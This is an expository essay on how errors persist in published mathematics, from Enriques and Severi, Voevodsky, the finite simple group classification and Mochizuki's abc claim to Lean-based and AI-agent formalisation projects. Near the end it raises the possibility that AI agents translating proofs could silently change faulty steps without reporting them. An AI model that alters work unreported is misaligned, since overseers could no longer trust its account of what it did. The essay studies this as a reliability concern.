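From the 1860s, Italian mathematicians led the study of algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi classified these surfaces, which mathematicians still regard as a breakthrough (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022, *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*). Over the complex numbers, the surfaces have four real dimensions, so nobody can picture them directly. The Italians relied on trained geometric intuition. Castelnuovo said in 1928 that giving it up would put out "the tenuous flame that can guide us in the dark forest".

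Severi distinguished formal rigour, meaning that each step follows, from substantial rigour, meaning that the argument describes the mathematical facts faithfully. Enriques made a similar distinction. A geometer who felt sure of the facts could treat a missing step as a matter of presentation rather than carelessness.

Enriques and Severi argued for decades about one theorem. Every algebraic surface has a number q, called its irregularity, and a space called its Picard variety, which describes how certain families of curves on the surface can vary. The theorem says that the Picard variety has dimension q. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Geometers accepted both until 1921, when Severi pointed out that they relied on the same unjustified assumption.

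Roughly, he and Enriques had counted the directions in which a curve could begin to move, and had assumed that it could actually move in all of them. This kind of assumption can fail. For example, suppose a point x on a line has to satisfy x² = 0. If x moves from 0 to 0.001, x² becomes only 0.000001, so the point seems free to move in a calculation that ignores such tiny squares, even though x = 0 is the only solution.

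Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 using methods from analysis, so it was not in doubt, but Enriques and Severi wanted a proof that stayed within algebraic geometry. Severi's former student Beniamino Segre published one in 1938, but it could not be repaired. In 1942 Enriques and Severi each published another in the same Swiss journal, and both proofs were wrong. Enriques admitted his mistake in a letter to Segre in 1945, and reported that Severi had found a radical error in his own version while lecturing on it. Enriques still believed that one of his earlier proofs was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete".

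He had a point. David Mumford, who called the controversy "endless and depressing", published a full algebraic treatment in 1966. It used Alexander Grothendieck's theory of schemes, which distinguishes x² = 0 from x = 0, and a theorem of Pierre Cartier, which implies that a Picard variety over the complex numbers has no false directions of this kind. Mumford thought that Enriques had the correct ideas but did not know how to define them precisely. So the gap was real, and Enriques probably could not have filled it with the tools he had.

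Severi's position made errors harder to correct. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, find that his work was careful before the First World War, but afterwards he trusted himself too much and paid less attention to rigour. He became the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and from 1939 he was president for life of a national mathematics institute he had founded. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that this authority let him publish and teach doubtful results as theorems. When Segre sent him a draft on Italian geometry, Severi complained that it undervalued his work and said Segre did not understand algebraic geometry deeply enough to judge it. A younger colleague who received such a letter had little to gain by questioning Severi's proofs.

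Authority is only part of the explanation, since Severi himself exposed the gap in 1921. But the decisive criticism came from people who did not depend on him. At the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians, Pierre Samuel and André Weil interrupted Severi's talk so often that he could not finish it.

In a fast-growing field, mathematicians can still publish new results before the basic proofs are secure. In the mid-1980s Mikhail Gromov introduced new techniques into symplectic geometry, which grew out of the mathematics of motion. Mathematicians from many areas then hurried to claim results, which Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) compares to the opening of a gold-rush town. Around 2012 Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim began publicly questioning whether some of the basic proofs were complete. Kenji Fukaya and his colleagues, who had written some of those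 proofs, defended their work and supplied a couple of hundred more pages of detail.

### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. His lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) describe two mistakes in his own papers.

One error that lasted for years was in a paper Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, which brings ideas from topology to the study of polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published the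 corrected argument in 2006.

Voevodsky's explanation was that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". People in this field already had reason to be careful, because Andrei Suslin had found a mistake in a lemma soon after Spencer Bloch published it in 1986. Voevodsky's paper offered a way around that lemma. The repair of Bloch's proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

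Voevodsky took much longer to accept the other mistake, although somebody had told him about it. Around 1990, he and Michael Kapranov claimed to have proved Grothendieck's idea that algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids can describe every space, if we ignore stretching and bending. An ∞-groupoid consists of points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky used a "strict" kind, in which the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly.

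In October 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that strict groupoids cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. The argument starts with a short calculation. Take deformations that begin and end at a path that never leaves its starting point. Two of them can be combined side by side, written a · b, or one after the other, written a ∘ b. These operations are independent, so

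(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d).

There is also a deformation e that does nothing, and combining it with another deformation in either way changes nothing. Inserting e into the rule gives

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a.

So a · b and b · a are exactly equal. In an actual space, one can usually only slide a · b around until it becomes b · a, and the way it slides can carry information, much as it matters which of two crossing strings passes over the other. On a sphere this information is nontrivial, and a strict groupoid cannot record it.

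Simpson concluded that if two earlier propositions in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper were true, its main result was false. But Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of this until the autumn of 2013.

He later gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson had not shown where their proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in Simpson's paper. He and his coauthor also already had strong reputations. Other researchers avoided the disputed result, but nobody came forward to challenge them on it.

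The first reason understates what Simpson's paper contributed. In its conclusion, Simpson called Kapranov and Voevodsky's argument "unclear on the question of identity elements", which is where e enters the calculation above. Simpson also suggested that their argument might work if e only had to do nothing up to a further deformation. Joyal and Kock later proved a version of this in dimension three, in *Weak units and homotopy 3-types*. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treated Simpson's result as proved and added a second argument for it, a year before Voevodsky changed his mind.

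Specialists could avoid using the faulty theorem, so they had little need to persuade its authors that it was wrong. An outsider who looked it up would have found a published theorem by two well-known mathematicians and a preprint that contradicted it. The two episodes were part of the reason Voevodsky turned to checking proofs by computer.

### A missing part of a very large proof

A finite group is a finite system of symmetries. Every finite group is built from "simple" groups, much as every whole number is built from primes. According to the classification of finite simple groups, each simple group belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced that the proof was complete.

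The proof divides the possible simple groups into cases, and the case of the "quasithin" groups was missing. These are roughly the small groups in one of the proof's main branches, and methods designed for large groups don't work on them. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on this case, but he never finished or published it.

Specialists knew about the manuscript. Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that when he asked them about the quasithin case, they told him it was not really a gap, only something nobody had written up. Serre could not see the difference, and an unfinished manuscript does leave a gap in the proof.

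Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of the quasithin case in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. They found no new simple group, so the experts had been right about the answer. But for about 20 years, many theorems depended on a result that nobody had completely proved. Mathematicians often use the classification to prove a theorem by checking that every group on the list has some property. If the list had left out a quasithin group without that property, the theorem could have been false.

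Dividing the work among mathematicians probably helped the gap last, because each author could check one part and assume that somebody else had taken care of the others. The announcement may also have discouraged people from working on the missing part, as Dobrushin and Minlos's announcement had done in Jaffe's field.

Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled another, smaller gap in 2008. The company Axiom Math did not announce a computer-checked version of the whole classification until October 2026.

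### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c, where a, b and c have no common divisor above 1. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is only 6. The conjecture says that for any fixed power k greater than 1, c is larger than dᵏ in only finitely many cases. With k = 1.2, the example 1 + 8 = 9 is one of them, since 6 to the power 1.2 is about 8.6.

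In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long altogether, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory and relied on years of his earlier work. A small group accepted the proof. Most of them were Japanese, but the number theorist Ivan Fesenko was an exception. Many other experts could not follow it.

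In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix left believing that it failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, an inequality on which the whole result depends. In their report, quoted by Brent, they wrote that the problem is so severe that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

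Mochizuki's inequality compares sizes measured in several separate copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that because the copies are alike, one can treat them as a single object without losing anything. When they did so, quantities that were supposed to match differed by factors of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. They thought the inequality had to allow for discrepancies this large, which made it too weak to prove anything.

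Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified away the essential part of his theory and did not know its background well enough. He insists that the copies must stay separate. In a later defence he pointed to a standard way of building a sphere by gluing together two copies of the plane of complex numbers. Each point t of one copy, other than 0, is glued to the point 1/t of the other. Somebody who treated the two planes as one because they are alike would conclude that t = 1/t, and would no longer get a sphere. Nobody disputes this example, but the two sides disagree about whether keeping the copies separate makes a comparable difference in Mochizuki's proof. Scholze and Stix could not find one.

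Scholze and Stix, unlike Simpson, had pointed to a particular step. The dispute continued because the two sides disagree about whether the simplified argument is still Mochizuki's. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) treats the controversy as a possible case of "deep disagreement", which resists rational resolution.

The proof appeared in 2021 in a refereed journal published by Mochizuki's institute. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, although the journal said he took no part in handling the papers. Publication changed few opinions, since anyone who doubted the proof could also doubt that the referees were independent. In 2024 Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona claimed to have a corrected version of the argument, but Mochizuki and Scholze both rejected it.

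Mochizuki began to argue in 2025 for formalising his theory in Lean. De Toffoli and Fontanari had doubted that this would be easy. It would require a great deal of preliminary work, and they agree with Aberdein that the people formalising the theory would have to decide whether the simplification is faithful. If Lean accepted a complete proof of the abc conjecture, the conjecture would be true whatever anyone thought of the theory behind it. But if an attempt failed at Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki's supporters could say that the people formalising it had misunderstood him.

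Until then, other mathematicians have good reason not to rely on the proof. An author has to convince readers who know the subject, and the experts outside Mochizuki's circle who tried hardest to understand this argument found a specific problem with it. Their objection is strong evidence against the proof, though it does not show that the conjecture is false.

### Corrections that stay out of print

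Thurston valued the knowledge that mathematicians share in conversation, including which published theorems are false. That knowledge is less useful to people outside the conversation, who have only the papers. *Errors in mathematics literature* (gaddeswarup, 2013) quotes a passage from Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) about "gray areas" where experts know that some proofs are incomplete or partly wrong. These experts, whom the speaker in the passage calls "the happy few", also know which results they can safely use.

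Castillo-Ramirez (2026) says in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that corrections usually circulate informally among mathematicians while the published paper stays unchanged. Over a few months, he used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five reports himself. Some gave counterexamples to stated theorems. These results don't establish an error rate for mathematics, because he chose the papers himself and doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

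One of the five was his own. In a 2023 paper, he and Ramón Ruiz-Medina had described certain functions incorrectly in a proof, although the theorem still seems to hold. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the error a few months before the AI did, but readers of the journal had no way to learn of it during that time.

Publishing a correction to someone else's work can be much harder. Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, describes an error he found in a main result of a research monograph, whose authors he does not name. According to him, nobody had noticed it for about 15 years, the monograph contained the only available proof, and other papers depended on the result. In June 2007 he sent the managing editor an eight-page note that explained the problem and largely repaired it. One of the authors replied that they had never claimed the statement he objected to, and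 that he might not understand their paper. Stoimenow concedes that the statement does not appear explicitly, but says the proof uses it.

In 2009 Stoimenow submitted the note as an erratum. The editor declined it, saying that corrections come from the original authors, and advised him to try an independent journal. By June 2012 at least eight other journals had rejected it. One editor relayed that there was a mistake, but that experts did not think it was hard to repair. A referee for another journal thought that someone should publish the correction, but was unsure whether that journal published corrections of this kind. An editor told a colleague of Stoimenow's, "Your paper is unsuitable for publication because it corrects another paper."

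Stoimenow concluded that mathematicians treat readers who report errors as outcasts because they see such readers as attacking the reputations of authors and journals. This is one side of a bitter dispute. He had been in conflict with one of the authors for about 13 years, had posted some of that author's referee reports on his website, and was out of work when he wrote. Some editors may have been avoiding the quarrel rather than the correction. But even if he was difficult to deal with, the journals could have asked someone neutral whether the proof was wrong. Stoimenow (2022) made the same complaint a decade later.

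Some journals do publish corrections by outsiders. Stoimenow mentions the *International Journal of Mathematics*, which published Károly Bezdek's counterexample to a claim in Wu-Yi Hsiang's disputed proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### Errata, retractions and withdrawals

A reader who finds a formal notice attached to a paper still has to work out how serious the problem is.

| Notice | Who normally issues it | What happens to the paper |
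|---|---|---|
| Erratum | The authors, through the journal | It stays in place, and the journal publishes the correction separately |
| Retraction | The journal, sometimes at the authors' request | It usually stays available, marked as retracted |
| arXiv withdrawal | The authors | A notice becomes the latest version, and earlier versions stay available |

An erratum can correct a misprint or take back a main theorem. In 2003, Daniel Biss published a theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Nikolai Mnëv reported a serious flaw in the proof in 2007, and Biss acknowledged it in an erratum in 2009. A reader who saw only the word "erratum" could easily have thought the problem was minor.

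In *Retractions aren't enough* (Retraction Watch, 2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman expects journals to keep using retractions rarely, and mostly to flag fraud. An author who made an honest mistake therefore has a reason to avoid having a paper labelled as retracted. Daniele Fanelli has proposed letting authors retract their own papers when an honest error has invalidated them. Gelman thinks this is fine but far too small a remedy, because he believes that tens of thousands of scientific papers are wrong and that journals correct or retract only a tiny fraction of them. He was writing about empirical science, but mathematicians face the same difficulty if anything like a third of their papers contain errors.

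Withdrawing a preprint is easier than retracting a journal article. The authors need no editor's permission, and they can explain the problem in a sentence. The old versions remain available, so readers can see what was wrong, which they could not do after Mittag-Leffler recalled Poincaré's memoir. But only the authors can withdraw a preprint. Simpson could post his own paper but not attach a warning to Kapranov and Voevodsky's. If a journal has also published the withdrawn paper, that version stays unchanged until the journal acts.

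### Does it pay to admit a mistake?

Authors who admit an error promptly keep other people's trust, save them from building on a false result, and have the best chance of repairing it themselves. Babai admitted his error and repaired it within days, but he was already famous. So is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who lists his own errors on his blog. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, he describes a problem that Alexander Razborov and others found in his 2004 proof of a lemma, which he had used in about half a dozen later papers. A well-known researcher can publish such a list with little risk to their career, and may even look better for it. Somebody applying for a first permanent job may lose a main result just when a hiring committee is counting papers.

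Authors are also tempted to stay silent about mistakes in little-read papers, because other people rarely discover them. As an invented example, suppose that admitting a mistake causes an author one unit of embarrassment, and that being exposed by someone else causes five. If there is a 10% chance that anyone else will ever notice, staying silent causes 0.5 units on average, so an author who cares only about reputation says nothing. If AI systems routinely search old papers and raise the chance to 50%, silence causes 2.5 units on average, and admitting the mistake becomes the better choice. Most mathematicians also care about the truth, but routine checking should still make honesty easier to choose, particularly if many authors have to publish corrections at once and each one attracts less attention.

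People who look for errors also have weak incentives, since they may spend weeks on a correction that brings little credit and annoys a senior colleague. One exception came in 2023, when the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars to the first person to publish a paper showing an inherent flaw in Mochizuki's theory.

Castillo-Ramirez would like every paper to have a public record of the mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. With such a record, readers of the original paper could have seen from 1998 that Simpson and Voevodsky disagreed, though it would not have settled their argument. Somebody would have to run the record and decide when a report counts as confirmed, which nobody was willing to do in Stoimenow's case.

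## Why did mathematicians start checking proofs by computer?

Errors can last for years even in proofs that are short enough to read. From the 1970s, mathematicians also produced proofs that no referee could check in full, because they relied on huge calculations or filled thousands of pages. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they need.

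### Two proofs that were too big for their referees

Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed for regions with five neighbours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced this case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of regions. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken argued that this map would have to contain an arrangement from their list, and they ruled out each one.

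To rule one out, they removed it from the map and coloured the rest, which is possible because a smaller map needs only four colours. They then had to show that they could colour the hole too, however the ring of regions around it was coloured, sometimes after Kempe's colour swaps. The largest rings had 14 regions. Such a ring has 3¹⁴ + 3 = 4,782,972 colourings in which neighbouring regions differ, or 199,291 if we ignore which colour is which. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check all the arrangements, and no reader could repeat that by hand.

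Readers also struggled with the part that Appel and Haken had written by hand. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of it for a master's thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on reading the proof and wrote their own, which used only 633 arrangements but still needed a computer.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

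The referees had found no errors, so Hales couldn't remove their last 1% of doubt by clarifying a particular step. In 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to write out the whole proof formally. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes his aim as convincing the world that the proof was correct. He expected the project to take about 20 years, but he and his collaborators finished in August 2014.

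### From special programs to one general checker

Appel and Haken wrote their program for one theorem. A bug could have made it skip a case without anybody noticing, and every new proof of this kind came with new programs for readers to examine. A proof assistant uses the same small program, called the kernel, to check every step of every proof. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but they can focus on checking it.

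Large calculations can still use fast programs that nobody has verified, as long as these programs produce something that the kernel can check. Flyspeck handled many of its inequalities like this. Suppose we know that x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7, and want to prove that x + y ≤ 3. A program can search in any way it likes for numbers to multiply the two inequalities by, and return 2 and 1. Twice the first inequality plus the second gives

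5x + 5y ≤ 15, so x + y ≤ 3.

The kernel only has to check this addition, so a bug in the search program could waste time but could not make the kernel accept a false inequality.

Another approach is to prove formally that the program is correct. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner did this for the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. They formalised the version with 633 arrangements, including both the calculation and the argument around it.

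### What writing a formal proof involves

Anyone writing a formal proof has to state every assumption and justify every step. For example, suppose we want to cancel a from both sides of a × b = a × c. With Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, this takes three lines:

```
theorem cancel (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (h : a * b = a * c) :
    b = c :=
  Nat.eq_of_mul_eq_mul_left ha h
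```

The first line introduces three natural numbers and two assumptions, labeled `ha` (a is greater than 0) and `h` (the equation). The second line is the conclusion. The third is the proof, which applies a theorem from the library to the two assumptions.

On paper, an author could easily forget to say that a is not 0, and a reader thinking only of positive numbers might never notice. If we delete that assumption, `ha`, here, the last line refers to something that no longer exists, and Lean rejects the proof. No other proof would work either, because the theorem is false without the assumption, as 0 × 2 = 0 × 3 shows.

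Research papers leave out much more than this. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, borrow Andrej Bauer's phrase "invisible mathematics" for what authors omit to keep their work readable. One of their sources used an equals sign between two objects that are not identical but can be matched up in an obvious way. In Lean, they had to spell out the matching and prove that it was compatible with everything else. The same source also had a definition that referred to all number systems of a certain kind. A collection that large can lead to paradoxes, and avoiding them took about 200 lines of Lean.

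Most omitted steps are harmless, but anyone who formalises a proof has to go through all of them, including any that neither the author nor any reader has checked.

### Scholze's doubts about his own proof

Voevodsky had complained that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument by a trusted author in detail. Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, worried that this was happening with one of his own proofs. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a theory that would let mathematicians use algebraic methods on spaces from analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. The theory depended on a theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. Scholze had struggled with its proof for much of 2019. It contained a long chain of estimates, and he found it hard to track how they depended on one another. Other mathematicians were studying his lecture notes, but he suspected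 that none of them had worked through the proof.

In December 2020 Scholze publicly asked people who used proof assistants to check the theorem, and called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Johan Commelin led the group that took this on in Lean. By the end of May 2021 they had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 they finished verifying the theorem.

The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions. The work also led Commelin to find an elementary substitute for an ingredient that had relied on advanced topology, and Scholze said he now understood better why the argument worked. He would have gained neither from a referee who said only that the proof seemed fine.

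### A misquoted theorem

In 2024, formalisation exposed an error that was almost 60 years old. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was leading a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error while translating some of the background mathematics, according to a news summary quoted by Wheeler (2024) on a forum about formal proof.

The error concerned divided powers, which behave like xⁿ/n! in number systems where dividing by n! may be impossible. In 1965 Norbert Roby published a proof that a general construction has divided powers. Other mathematicians later used his construction to develop crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of them use the construction without examining how it works.

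Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández trace the mistake to the proof of Roby's Lemma 8, where he misquoted his own 1963 theorem. That theorem describes what happens to the construction when one moves to a larger number system. The objects that go into the construction have to be enlarged too, but in 1965 Roby left them unchanged.

The complex numbers give a counterexample to the misquoted theorem. A complex number has two coordinates over the real numbers, so Roby's construction gives polynomials in two variables. Over the complex numbers it has one coordinate, and the construction gives polynomials in one variable. The misquoted theorem would imply that allowing complex coefficients turns the polynomials in two variables into polynomials in one variable, which is false.

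Roby's main theorem is true despite the mistake in his first proof. He published another proof in 1968, and in 1978 Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a third, which follows his original idea but avoids the mistake. Bernstein notes that Buzzard's account mentions errors in Berthelot and Ogus's appendix too, though Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández consider its argument satisfactory. Anyone who used the theorem was therefore relying on a true result, which probably helps explain why the mistake in the first proof lasted so long.

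AI systems soon overtook Buzzard's project. In September 2026, Anthropic completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, described in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of it with the original papers. None of the differences he investigated was an error in the literature. But some of the formal results cover only the special curves that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce, so the formal proof does not check everything the papers claim.

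### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof, at about 15,000 pages, although Scientific American notes that some people put the figure closer to 10,000. In a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one participant thought people had no hope of formalising such a long proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

Two years later the company Axiom Math met the challenge. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original. By comparison, Mathlib had 2.25 million lines in April 2026, after eight and a half years of work (Buzzard, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, 2026).

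Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions like `ha` in the example above. Axiom lists 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve. Some published statements were false, and Bernstein counts more than 30 claims for which Axiom gave counterexamples.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that no simple group is missing from the list. For an example of an unbalanced group, take all the rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps. Let t be the one that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also swaps cards 3 and 4. The rearrangements that commute with t, meaning that it doesn't matter whether we do them before or after t, form a smaller group. Within it, the three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7 (counting the one that leaves them alone) form a normal subgroup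 with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is a piece that can be used to break a group down.

The full group of rearrangements is simple, so it has no such piece of its own. A group is unbalanced if, for some element t that undoes itself when repeated, the elements that commute with t have an odd-sized piece that does not come from an odd-sized piece of the whole group. The group of rearrangements is therefore unbalanced.

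The theorem classifies the groups in which this happens. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way. The classification therefore depended on a faulty proof for 22 years after Aschbacher and Smith dealt with the quasithin groups in 2004.

People still have to confirm that Axiom's formal statement describes the right groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the statement's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

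### Many local errors, few lost theorems

These results fit the pattern in Bergman's reviews, where errors were common but usually did not invalidate the theorem. Paulson, Eberl and colleagues, who formalise proofs, described the same pattern when they compared experiences on a mailing list for Isabelle, another proof assistant. Eberl thought it "at most a slight exaggeration" to say that formalising any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. Most are easy to fix, and he thinks people usually don't publish them because they are so minor. He also gave an example of a proof that could not easily be repaired, where the solution was to prove a stronger result by a much more complicated argument.

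Serious errors took longer to turn up. In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, Chow (2020) recalled that a few years earlier there had seemed to be no convincing examples of significant errors, but that by 2020 there were. Paulson (2020) replied with another example, an error that one of his postdocs had found in a quantum games paper with nearly a thousand citations.

One could object that people have mostly formalised theorems that were already unlikely to be false. Buzzard argues that they have always picked targets that look impressive but that the available tools can handle. His examples include the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, whose proofs are long but concern simple objects. We may also hear less about failed projects, because somebody who got stuck formalising a false theorem might blame their own lack of time and never report it.

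This objection's point about difficulty has weakened since April 2026, when Buzzard said that AI could not formalise an arbitrary 700-page textbook. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of an entire 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The classification also brought in many papers that nobody would have chosen for their fame. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Scholze chose his theorem because he doubted the proof.

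But all these works support results that many mathematicians use, and some already had unusually careful readers. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues kept a public list of corrections to their revised proof of the classification. In this list, *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, they thank 18 people by name for finding errors, which is more attention than most papers get.

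Some other published theorems turned out to be false or were left without a proof. Bernstein lists a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. Many people used it until Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics* and wrote that he did not know whether it was true. In cryptography, researchers found an error in the 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that had become an international standard, and used the error to devise practical attacks.

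Formalisation can also miss errors in the original papers. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI system may change an argument while translating it into formal language, so a successful formal proof does not show the written one was correct. If Axiom's agents replaced some faulty steps without reporting the changes, the published proofs contain more errors than the company counted.

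The evidence that few theorems are lost therefore comes mainly from the most heavily used parts of mathematics. Finding out whether the same is true of ordinary papers would require formalising a random sample and following each paper's arguments closely. Google DeepMind's collection covers far more ordinary work, but people still have to verify its findings.

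## When a computer accepts a proof, why trust the computer?

Lean, like any program, can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. AI systems now write much of the code that Lean checks, so trust in a result can't depend on the author's good faith.

### From source code to kernel

An author writes source code, which is usually not a complete proof because it may tell Lean to search for some of the steps or to run programs that the author has written. Compiling the code carries out these instructions and produces a much longer proof with every step explicit. The kernel then checks this proof. As with Flyspeck's search programs, a mistake made before this check should not make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

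Lean can also save the explicit proof in a file, called an export. This file contains no instructions to run, so other people can check the proof with different programs without running any of the author's code.

The kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but a proof has to start from something. Lean has three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements are equal if each implies the other.
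- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: if we decide to treat related objects as the same, as we do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, they become equal.

Mathematicians use all three ideas routinely. But an author can add other axioms, so Lean has a command that lists the ones a theorem depends on. The list also exposes `sorry`, a placeholder that assumes a result without proving it. For example, this code claims that there are infinitely many twin primes, which is an unsolved problem:

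```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles this with a warning, and the list of axioms for `twin_primes` includes `sorryAx`. People use `sorry` for honest reasons, mostly to outline a long proof before filling in the steps, but a finished proof should not contain it.

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if Lean's logic contradicted itself. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, since that set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Set theory avoids the problem by restricting which sets exist. Lean uses type theory, in which nobody can write such a definition. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner translated ordinary set theory into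 a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. This suggests that someone who trusts set theory with these axioms has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published a guide on his blog, Xena, to what people can conclude when they hear that Lean has checked a proof. He recommended asking four questions, especially if an AI wrote the code:

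1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the checker?

Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to answer question 1 by comparing the two statements, because Lean has no access to what the author meant.

Compiling a formal proof can be hard, as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, wanted to see how far its AI, Claude, could get with the theorem. A team of Claude agents started on 7 August 2026 and finished in 11 days. According to a technical report by Anthropic, the proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines, according to Hales.

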